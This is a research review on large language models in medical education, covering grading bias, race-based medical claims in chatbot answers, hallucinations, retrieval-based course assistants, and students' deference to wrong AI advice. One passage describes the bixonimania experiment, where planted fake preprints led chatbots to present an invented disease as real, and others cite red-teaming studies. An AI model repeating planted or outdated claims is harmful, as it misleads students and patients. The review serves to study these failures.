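Human graders agree more closely on short written answers than on communication. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three people graded 902 answers from exams on liver and digestive diseases. Their agreement was 0.90 to 0.92 on a kappa scale that penalises large differences more than small ones. A model that reached only 0.8 on these answers would be noticeably worse than another human grader, although 0.8 would be excellent for grading communication.

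### How much human examiners differ

Examiners in clinical exams differ far more than graders of short answers do. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that differences in strictness account for up to 29 percent of the variation in scores in some OSCEs. In Gao and colleagues' study, differences between examiners accounted for 37 percent of the variation in faculty scores that remained after accounting for the model's score and the case. The share was 52 percent for communication.

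The strictest of the ten examiners gave a median of 87.2 points and the most generous gave 95. The model's medians for the same ten groups ranged only from 89 to 94, so most of the spread probably came from the examiners rather than from real differences between the groups, which had eight to ten students each. No student was graded by two human examiners, so the study can't show whether the model's scores differed from the examiners' scores more than two examiners' scores would have differed from each other. The examiners had received only a brief introduction to the scoring guide, and proper training might have made their scores more consistent.

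Human judgments can also depend on who the student is. Earlier studies found that supervisors more often praise women for personal qualities and men for professional ones. *Evaluation of bias and gender/racial concordance based on sentiment analysis* looked for bias in supervisors' written evaluations of students after hospital placements. Software rated how positive each text was, and the researchers found no clear evidence of bias by gender, race or ethnicity. They also checked whether the evaluations differed when the student and supervisor shared a gender or race.

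This null result is only weak evidence that the groups were evaluated alike. The software classed 98 percent of the evaluations as positive, and most of the rest said that the supervisor had seen little of the student, so the measure had little room to show a difference between groups. It also can't separate praise for being "kind" from praise for being "brilliant", since both words are positive. The same lack of variation would make it hard for a model to grade students from these texts. In this study, how positive an evaluation was had no significant association with the student's final grade.

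### Whether scores depend on who the student is

The best test of fairness keeps the content of an answer the same and changes only the student's name, accent or language proficiency. There is little medical evidence of this kind. A review by Zhang and colleagues found limited evidence on fairness, and Gao and colleagues say that the effects of accent, language proficiency, culture and disability on communication scores still need explicit tests.

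*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can, 2026), a medical review, reports that four studies found that automated scoring marked non-native English speakers down by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. That would be a large effect, but the review does not identify the four studies. The only study of automated scoring in its summary table tested school science answers and mostly found no bias. Schools shouldn't rely on the figure until someone can trace it to the original studies.

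In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on science answers by Californian eighth-graders that people had already scored from 0 to 2. With about 1,000 or more answers per question from English learners, the model's scores showed about the same gap between these learners and other students as the human scores did.

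With only about 200 such answers, the gap narrowed significantly in two versions of the model, from 0.49 points under human scoring to 0.37 when half the training answers came from learners and 0.14 when all of them did. The version trained only on learners' answers was wrong nearly half the time, so the smaller gap was not a gain in fairness. More importantly, the study treated the human scores as correct. If teachers had marked learners too harshly, a model that reproduced the gap perfectly would be just as harsh.

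A newer study from general education, *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), separates what students know from how well they express it. It used 116 answers by German ninth-graders to a physics question about two astronauts who can hear each other only when their helmets touch. An expert had scored each answer once for understanding and once for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling. Eleven automated graders, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then scored the understanding.

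Among answers that the expert had rated equally on understanding, all 11 graders were more likely to score an answer too low when its language was weaker, and the effect was statistically significant for five. Each one-point drop on the five-step language scale multiplied the odds of too low a score by 1.3 to 3.9. If 10 percent of well-written answers were scored too low, roughly 13 to 30 percent of answers one step weaker in language would be. Only two graders, neither a prompted LLM, gave significantly more undeserved marks to better-written answers.

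The pattern is plausible in medicine too, since a student may understand heart failure but describe it clumsily. But the study used only one question and didn't compare well-written and poorly written versions of the same answer, so some other difference between the answers could explain the pattern.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,600 essays by US school students and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native speaker of English. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the topic. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native.

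This doesn't show that the model penalised writers for being non-native speakers. Essays that reveal the writer's first language probably contain more unusual phrasing, which may make them harder to score, and language is a legitimate part of an essay grade. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language.

*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of second-language testing, includes four studies that looked for biased scoring. Two found no significant difference between groups, and two found harsher scores for less proficient learners. The groups in the reviewed studies had a median of only 34 people, so the two studies that found no difference could easily have missed a moderate bias.

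There is even less evidence on gender. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, cite research in which models gave more positive assessments when prompts contained men's names than when the same prompts contained women's names. This finding is a reason to test clinical grading for the same effect, but it does not show that the effect exists there.

The evidence that models undervalue knowledge when a student expresses it poorly comes almost entirely from outside medicine, but it is better than the evidence that models react to a student's identity.

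### Second ratings, appeals and audits

A second rating catches errors that only one of the two graders makes. If speech software garbles a student's question but the examiner hears it correctly, the scores will differ and the item will go to an expert. The expert needs the recording, because someone who reads only the transcript will agree with the model and mark the student down. Keeping recordings also raises privacy questions.

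A second rating doesn't help when both graders make the same mistake. Feser and Tschisgale point out that teachers also underrate clumsy explanations, so a teacher and a model may agree on a score that is too low. They suggest having software pick out poorly worded answers and send them to a teacher with a reminder to judge only the content. They have not tested whether the reminder helps.

Appeals can catch some of these shared errors if students can see the transcript and the mark for each item. A student who knows she asked about chills can point to the line where the software wrote "skills". But she has no reason to report a mark she didn't earn, and she can't tell from her own result that the model gives everyone with her accent a slightly lower communication score.

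A school has to audit the scores of many students to find that kind of bias, whether or not the law requires it. It could compare the average gap between two groups under human and model scoring, as Guo and colleagues did. If native speakers led by two points with human examiners and by four with the model, the model would need investigation. Small schools will struggle to do this reliably. With scores as spread out as the model's in Gao and colleagues' study, a school would need about 83 students in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference in average scores.

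Swapping details within transcripts requires fewer students because each transcript is compared with an altered copy of itself. A school can have the model score the same transcripts under different names, although it would be simpler to remove the names before scoring. To check the effect of accents, it can correct a sample of transcripts by hand and have the model score both versions. If the corrections mainly raise the scores of students with certain accents, the speech software is at fault, and the school can replace it while keeping the rest of the system.

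## False and outdated medical claims in study material

A false statement in a handout, or in a chatbot's explanation to a student working alone, leaves no scores that a school can check, unlike a wrong answer key or a grading error. The best-documented examples concern race-based medicine, meaning rules and beliefs that treat race as a biological difference between patients. Medical bodies have dropped many of these rules, but the texts that contain them still exist.

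### Race-based medicine in the chatbots of 2023

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots for false and outdated claims about race. Four physicians wrote nine questions based on discarded formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical students and residents. Between May and August 2023, the team asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, clearing the chat after each run. Two physicians read all 45 answers from each model, and a third settled disagreements.

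| Topic of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Genetic basis of race | Almost all appropriate, but Claude called race a social construct and then hinted at a biological basis |
| Kidney function, with and without mention of a Black woman | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 brought in race in some runs of both versions |
| Lung capacity, race not mentioned | No race-based content |
| Lung capacity of a Black woman or a Black man | Race-based content from all four models |
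| Skin thickness | All four described racial differences that do not exist |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right every time, some Claude answers gave biological reasons for a difference, and Bard made unsupported claims about Black patients' beliefs |
| Brain size | All correct |

The faults did not appear in every run. If a model gives a race-based answer one time in five, a teacher who asks once will miss the fault 80 percent of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time. The wording of the question also affected some answers. The lung answers contained racial adjustments only when the question named a race, probably because text about racial differences is more likely to follow the words "Black woman". The kidney rule appeared even when the question did not mention race.

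### The kidney equation

The kidney error changes the estimated glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a number that doctors act on. GFR is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories use an equation to estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out. A GFR that stays below 60 for more than three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

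The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients on the grounds that they have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls this a misconception without evidence. The equation's successor, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, also adjusted for race, multiplying the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The table shows the results of the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement for a 43-year-old man with 1.55 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, using both equations as printed in *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility*.

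| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 142 |
| Factor for his creatinine | × 0.518 | × 0.521 |
| Factor for his age | × 0.739 | × 0.765 |
| Estimate if he is not Black | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Estimate if he is Black | 54.0 × 1.159 = 62.6 | 56.6 |

Under the old rule, this blood test result put a Black man above the threshold of 60 and a white man below it, so the white man could receive a diagnosis that the Black man missed. A US task force therefore recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the equation without race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) dates the consensus to 2021. Two years later, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still gave the argument about muscle as a justification for the old adjustment.

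The 2021 equation is not the right answer everywhere, though. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* reports that European laboratories use the 2009 equation without the race factor, and that the 2021 equation is less accurate for people who are not Black. A chatbot that gives a student in Madrid the 2009 equation may be right, provided it leaves out the race factor of 1.159. In the cohort studied in *When equations disagree*, up to 29 percent no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease after a switch from the 2009 equation to the 2021 one.

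### Why a model repeats a dropped rule

A model trained on text from many years learns both the old rule and the new one. The 2009 equation was in use for more than a decade and appears throughout the papers, textbooks and lecture slides of that time. Those texts remain after a new guideline is published, and training a model to predict text does not teach it which rule is in force. Omiye and colleagues add that the models do not assess the quality of the research they learn from.

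Newer texts also repeat the old rule. The metformin paper prints both equations in full, with the factor of 1.159, and uses the 2009 version as its reference. Even an article that condemns the race factor has to mention it, so the number of texts containing the old rule keeps growing after the rule has been abandoned.

Developers can suppress particular errors late in training, when people rate a model's answers. Omiye and colleagues suggest this may be why the models did well on the genetics of race. A rater without medical training would probably recognise a racist claim about brain size but not an obsolete kidney formula.

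A model is much more likely to give the right formula if a teacher asks for "the 2021 CKD-EPI equation" by name, but the teacher must already know that the equation has changed.

### Tests of later models

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested two of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 gave sound answers about the genetics of race, lung capacity and brain size, but a closer reading of the answers still found some of the faults from 2023.

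Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the kidney rule more precisely in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients, each either Black or white, with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, and asked three models to estimate every patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to each model's answers. The fitted equation shows by what factor the model raises its estimate when the patient is Black.

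| | Factor for Black patients | What it does to an estimate of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 54.4 |

GPT-4 reproduced the old race factor almost exactly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it. The estimates were also poor for reasons unrelated to race. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, while the 2021 equation gave an average of 92.7 for the same patients. A student would do better to ask a model for the equation, check it and work out the result on a calculator.

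The study is recent, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are generally better at medical questions, so these figures probably overstate the problem today. This is uncertain because published repeats of the kidney test on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The Claude and Gemini versions were about the same age but gave very different results, so a school can't judge a model by its release date alone.

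The best recent evidence is on pain. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, descriptions of patients in pain. Versions of each case differed only in the patient's race and sex, which the text either stated or suggested through a name. In the main comparison, none of the 1,386 differences between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale.

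This is a good result, and Young and Matthews note that findings of bias in this field vary with the generation of the model. By comparison, they cite a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed in false biological differences between Black and white people. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because one part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models also disagreed widely, giving the same white male reference patient the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A student who asks two chatbots about the dose may therefore get different answers for reasons unrelated to race.

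Rating a patient's pain is also a different task from answering a question about race. A model could rate pain the same way for patients of all races and still repeat a racial myth when a student asks about pain thresholds.

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and the researchers told the models that everything else was equal. Most of the models attributed the higher risk to Black and Hispanic children in most versions of the question.

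The obesity example is less clear-cut than the kidney rule because Black and Hispanic children in the US do have higher rates of obesity, so the models' answers had a factual basis. But the question held everything else equal, including the income and surroundings that explain much of the gap. A student who reads such an answer could conclude that race itself causes obesity. Study material should give the reasons for the difference along with the figures.

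### Invented facts, invented references and omissions

An outdated fact has a real source, so a student who looks it up may find a respectable paper that confirms it. Checking the date of the current guideline is more useful. Other kinds of false or misleading material need different checks.

Omiye and colleagues found that the chatbots had made up some of their equations for kidney function and lung capacity. A model can also state a rule correctly but apply it wrongly. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking GPT-3.5 when a patient whose last period began on 1 September would give birth. The model gave the standard rule of adding 280 days, but added only about 90 and answered 30 November. The right answer is 8 June, or 7 June in a leap year.

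Chang and colleagues also measured how often such errors occur by running 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT. Eighty people, including clinicians, students and engineers, wrote the prompts to expose faults. Reviewers found factual errors in 156 of the 1,504 answers, or 10.4 percent. The rate was 14.9 percent for GPT-3.5, 7.2 percent for GPT-4 and 10.9 percent for the later GPT-4o. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer but at least one of the newer versions did not.

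The error rate was higher for questions from ordinary users. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), 34 people at a US university asked four models about real or imagined health problems, and physicians judged about 76 percent of the 212 answers accurate. GPT-4o did best, at 85 percent, but it supplied only 26 of the answers. Each answer was judged by only one physician.

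Neither figure shows how often a student who asks a routine question will get a false answer. Chang's participants were trying to make the models fail, and Mingole's were competing for prizes, including $1,000 for the most harmful responses. The models they tested are also old. Definitions differ between studies, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, not only false or unsourced statements.

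Invented references are the easiest fault to catch, because a student can search for the title. Kim and Vajravelu (2025), in *Assessing the Current Limitations of Large Language Models*, warn that ChatGPT readily produces fabricated or inaccurate references when a user asks for sources. Fabricated references often look real because journal names, surnames and titles follow regular patterns. The warning is based on older versions, and a reliable error rate for references that current models give medical students is hard to find. Chatbots that search the web can link to a real page, which should make invented references rarer, but the student still has to check whether the page supports the claim.

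Omissions are harder to notice than false claims, since every sentence in the answer may be true. An explanation of an infection might name the right antibiotic but leave out how long to take it. Kim and Vajravelu describe a study in which most of GPT-3.5's correct answers were incomplete, with decision thresholds, treatments or treatment durations missing. In another study they cite, GPT-4o scored only 53.3 percent for completeness on clinical cases. ChatGPT often gave the missing information when asked about that point alone, but students won't ask if they don't know that something is missing.

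Newer models may still have this weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a 2026 study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time but did poorly at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms. A poor list may include wrong illnesses as well as omit correct ones, so the result doesn't measure omission alone. But the list is much of what a student is supposed to learn from a case, and a correct final diagnosis can make its errors harder to notice.

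### The disease that didn't exist

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that someone has planted. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where a model's information comes from. In early 2024, she and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

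The preprints about the made-up disease contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot had called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini had attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies before bixonimania.

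The experiment shows that a handful of pages can be enough to make chatbots give false answers. It doesn't show how often this happens, because neither account gives the number of questions or the share of false answers. The cause is also uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result largely to training data collected from the web, but the false answers appeared within months, and a chatbot that searched the web and summarised the preprints would produce the same answers without any new training. If that is what happened, having a chatbot search the open web would cause the errors rather than correct them.

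People also mistook the false disease for a real one. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström says made the chatbots treat it as better established. Before the preprint server removed both preprints, a student who checked the reference and looked for peer-reviewed support would have found both, and could have discovered that the disease was false only by reading the preprint.

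### How retrieval works in a course assistant

The main technical remedy for false claims is retrieval, in which the model answers from documents that a school can choose. To build a course assistant, staff first collect approved documents, such as lecture notes, textbook chapters and current guidelines. The software cuts them into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

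Suppose a student then asks, "How do I estimate kidney function?" The software converts the question to numbers in the same way and finds the few passages whose numbers are closest. One should be the handout on the 2021 equation. The software puts these passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from them, cite them, and say when they don't contain the answer. The model then writes its reply from a prompt that includes the right equation.

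Drawing answers from a collection of course materials helps most with outdated facts, because staff can replace one handout and change every later answer that uses it. Retraining the model would cost far more. Citations also let the student check the answer against its source. A fake disease described in a preprint can't enter an answer through the collection unless somebody adds that preprint.

Some evidence suggests that models make fewer errors when they can search the web. Kim and colleagues found that web search and step-by-step reasoning both lowered hallucination rates, although a considerable number of hallucinations remained. But in tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 made factual errors in 8.5 percent of answers with internet access and 7.2 percent without it. The difference, five answers out of 376, is too small to show that internet access increased errors, but the tests gave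 no sign of an improvement either.

Mingole and colleagues came closer to testing a course assistant. They gave their models access to a comprehensive medical curriculum and had seven medical professionals compare the answers with those the same models gave without it. The professionals' preferences differed significantly from model to model, so retrieval did not help every model equally. Preference is an imperfect measure, because a reader may prefer a fluent answer from memory to a correct one that stays close to a textbook passage. The differences are still a reason for a school to test retrieval with the model it plans to use.

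### What retrieval can't fix

Retrieval passes on errors in the source documents. If the collection still includes a 2016 lecture with the race factor, the assistant can quote and cite it correctly. The school's approval makes this worse in one way, because it gives students a good reason to trust the source.

The search can also pick the wrong passage. Suppose a student asks how to estimate kidney function "in a Black patient". The 2016 lecture may match the question better than the new handout, because the lecture discusses Black patients and the handout doesn't mention race. Removing a rule from a document can thus make the correct document harder to find. Adding a sentence to the handout explaining that the equation no longer adjusts for Black patients would be safer than deleting the lecture, because the handout would then match the question too.

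When the right passage is missing, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory. It can also misread a passage that it does have. In tests by Chang and colleagues, 26 of 172 responses to summarisation requests (about 15 percent) contained factual errors. Kim and colleagues describe a model that wrongly reported an irregular pulse even though it had the patient's case record.

Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can be less effective when a model has difficulty reconciling the retrieved passage with its training data. This matters for medical schools because a change in guidelines creates this kind of conflict.

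Search errors and reading errors compound. For example, if the search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions and the model reads it correctly 95 percent of the time, about 86 percent of answers are based on a correct reading of the right passage. For the remaining questions, the result depends on whether the model declines to answer or guesses.

A school can easily estimate its assistant's error rate by having staff write 60 questions with known answers, including several on rules that have changed, and check the replies. If all 60 are right, the true error rate on questions like these is probably below 5 percent. Some questions should assume something false, because students who are confidently wrong will ask questions like "Since Black patients have more muscle, how much do I add to their GFR?" *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, notes that indirect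 questions in an assertive tone were particularly likely to trigger errors in the study by Chang and colleagues.

### Teachers as fact-checkers

Most schools that use model-written material rely on teachers to catch false claims. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* describes this approach in a course for 81 first-year students in Dubai. The students wrote the clinical cases using public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

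The groups first gave the chatbot a learning objective and a short outline of the biochemistry, such as the key step in a pathway and the hormones that control it. They then asked it for a patient, laboratory values and questions with brief explanations. In one case, students had to suggest why a patient with type 2 diabetes was tired despite normal stores of glycogen, the form in which muscles store sugar. The groups revised each draft, and teachers checked that it was factually correct and matched the objectives.

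Neither the paper's abstract nor its account of the checks gives the number of errors that teachers caught. Students in the focus groups raised concerns about accuracy, which varied between the chatbots. Grades were higher than in the 2019 class, which took the same course before such chatbots existed, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically. They also caution that the course included the students' own work, group discussions and teachers' checks, so the improvement can't be credited to AI alone.

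The course's rule against treatment recommendations is worth copying. The prompts excluded them, and teachers checked that none appeared in the material. The rule was meant to keep first-year students focused on biochemistry, but it also removes the content most likely to be out of date. Unlike the steps by which the body breaks down glycogen, the recommended drugs for diabetes may change within ten years.

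Later courses have to teach treatment, so they need other safeguards. *A Generational Approach to Neurology Education* recommends that teachers review generated cases and that students verify claims against peer-reviewed or institutional sources, but it does not present either safeguard as tested. Teachers would catch more errors if the draft came with a list of every dose, threshold and guideline it used, each with a source and a date. They could then focus on the claims most likely to have changed. The list would not show what the draft left out, so teachers would also need to write down the essential points before reading the draft.

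## Whether students take in a model's errors

A false statement in study material does harm only if a student sees it, believes it, remembers it and acts on it. With the old kidney equation, for example, a student has to read about the race factor in an answer, believe it, remember it on a hospital ward and apply it to a Black patient's blood test. Some errors drop out at each step. Suppose one answer in ten contains a false claim, and students believe 60 percent of these claims, remember half of those a month later and act on half of what they remember. Then 1.5 percent of answers lead to a wrong decision.

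Audits of model output cover only the first step. Most experiments with people test the second step and part of the fourth, because participants act on the advice by choosing a diagnosis or drug for a hypothetical patient. Few test the third.

### Trials of wrong advice

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical placements. Each answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw explanations that the researchers had designed to be plausible but wrong, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises.

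According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), the students got 21 percent of the questions right with no explanation, 23 percent with correct explanations and 9 percent with misleading ones. In the misled group, 70 percent of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation argued for. These students therefore chose that option about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent in the group without explanations.

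Correct and incorrect explanations both raised students' confidence, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who read incorrect explanations were similarly confident in both cases, so they could no longer rely on their doubts to tell them which answers to look up.

Correct explanations raised scores by only 2 points, which is hard to explain because students followed wrong ones 64 percent of the time and should have followed correct ones about as often. Perhaps the correct explanations discussed the case without pointing to an option as clearly as the misleading ones did. If so, the trial overstates how much the harm from explanations exceeds the benefit. The questions had five options, so guessing alone would score 20 percent. They were also very hard for these students,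 who had little knowledge of their own to check a bad explanation against.

Qualified doctors also follow planted errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was nearer 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss might have been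 larger if everyone had used the advice.

Planted errors may be more persuasive than the ones a model makes by itself. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) incidentally recorded an unplanted error. In the trial, at the University of Marburg in Germany, 34 students diagnosed three patients, first without a language model and then with ChatGPT-4o. One patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis for four months. ChatGPT's first suggestion to 23 of the students was juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts before the age of 16. One student had named that disease before using ChatGPT, but 13 did afterwards, and the number with the correct diagnosis fell from 25 to 18.

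Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, also used a model's own errors, and separated the effect of its explanations from that of its advice. They asked 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose drugs for 15 patients each, and paid them according to their accuracy. All the students received GPT-4o's recommendations, which were right 73 percent of the time, and half also read its reasons. Reading the reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The students couldn't use the quality of an explanation to tell good advice from bad, probably because the model's explanations are as fluent for a wrong drug as for a right one.

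### Spotting errors when asked to look

Participants in the trials were solving a case and weren't told to look for mistakes, but trainees who are told to judge a model's answers don't do much better. In *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), 137 general practice trainees in China judged ChatGPT-4o's answers to exam questions. Half the answers were wrong. The median trainee accepted 86 percent of the right answers and 74 percent of the wrong ones.

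If these trainees checked 100 answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, as ChatGPT-4o was on the full exam, they would accept about 69 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Checking would therefore lower the share of wrong answers only from 20 percent to about 18 percent of those accepted. The trainees worked in supervised groups and couldn't look anything up, so the figures reflect unaided judgement. A student at home can check a textbook, but first needs some reason to doubt the answer.

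Students close to graduating also had trouble telling a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed 148 final-year students at Imperial College London ten answers by GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. On the median question, 61 percent of students judged the answer correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing, and 56 percent did so for a sound reason. The students were about eight weeks from their final exams and might have done better after revising.

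Newer models make fewer mistakes than the models in these two studies, but their mistakes may be harder to spot, and people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

### Why beginners struggle to check a tutor

To check a model's explanation, a student needs the knowledge that the explanation is supposed to supply. Two of the Marburg students had diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis before ChatGPT suggested the juvenile disease. They asked it about the age limit and kept their own correct answer. A student who has never heard of an age limit has no reason to ask about it and can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

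A study of skin diagnosis by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, supports this account. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care doctors. A language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

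Laypeople only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to list possible diseases, so their results are not fully comparable. But the pattern also held between individuals. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who did worst without help deferred most.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in a study of 27 readers by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The product was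 simulated and gave no fluent explanations. The review identified no study that had directly tested whether such explanations make automation bias worse.

Results from Khanna and colleagues, who sorted their students by ability and confidence, seem to contradict all this. Explanations helped weak but overconfident students most, by 9.9 percentage points. Able students who were properly unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice.

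Part of the reason may be that bad advice can lower the score only of a student who would otherwise have chosen the right drug. Accuracy therefore understates the harm to a beginner, who may go from knowing nothing about a drug to being sure of something false. The rise in confidence that Teng and colleagues measured is a better sign of that harm than the fall in scores.

### When the model helps

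The same trials also provide good evidence for using a model. Across the three Marburg cases, students with ChatGPT named the right disease 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a control group who could use websites and books. They also did slightly better than ChatGPT alone (71.6 percent), so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The students with ChatGPT spent longer on each case and looked at it twice, which may explain some of the gain, but it can't explain their results on a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85 percent of them diagnosed correctly and nobody in the control group did.

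Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained most. There was no control group, so a second look at the case may also have helped. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They knew it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved.

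Students do not always defer to a model. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well. After a student chose one diagnosis, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students switched only about 15 percent of the time. They had clinical knowledge and had already committed to an answer, unlike the students who were shown a misleading explanation along with a question they couldn't answer.

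A model helps students on balance only if its advice is right often enough. If correct advice raises accuracy by 6.3 points and wrong advice lowers it by 4.9, gains and losses cancel out when 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or 44 percent, of the advice is right. The table gives this break-even point for three groups of students. The third group comes from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which radiography students saw an AI's verdict and a heat map instead of a written explanation.

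| Study | Right advice (points) | Wrong advice (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | +2 | −12 | 86% |
| Khanna and colleagues | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | +13.0 | −9.6 | 42% |

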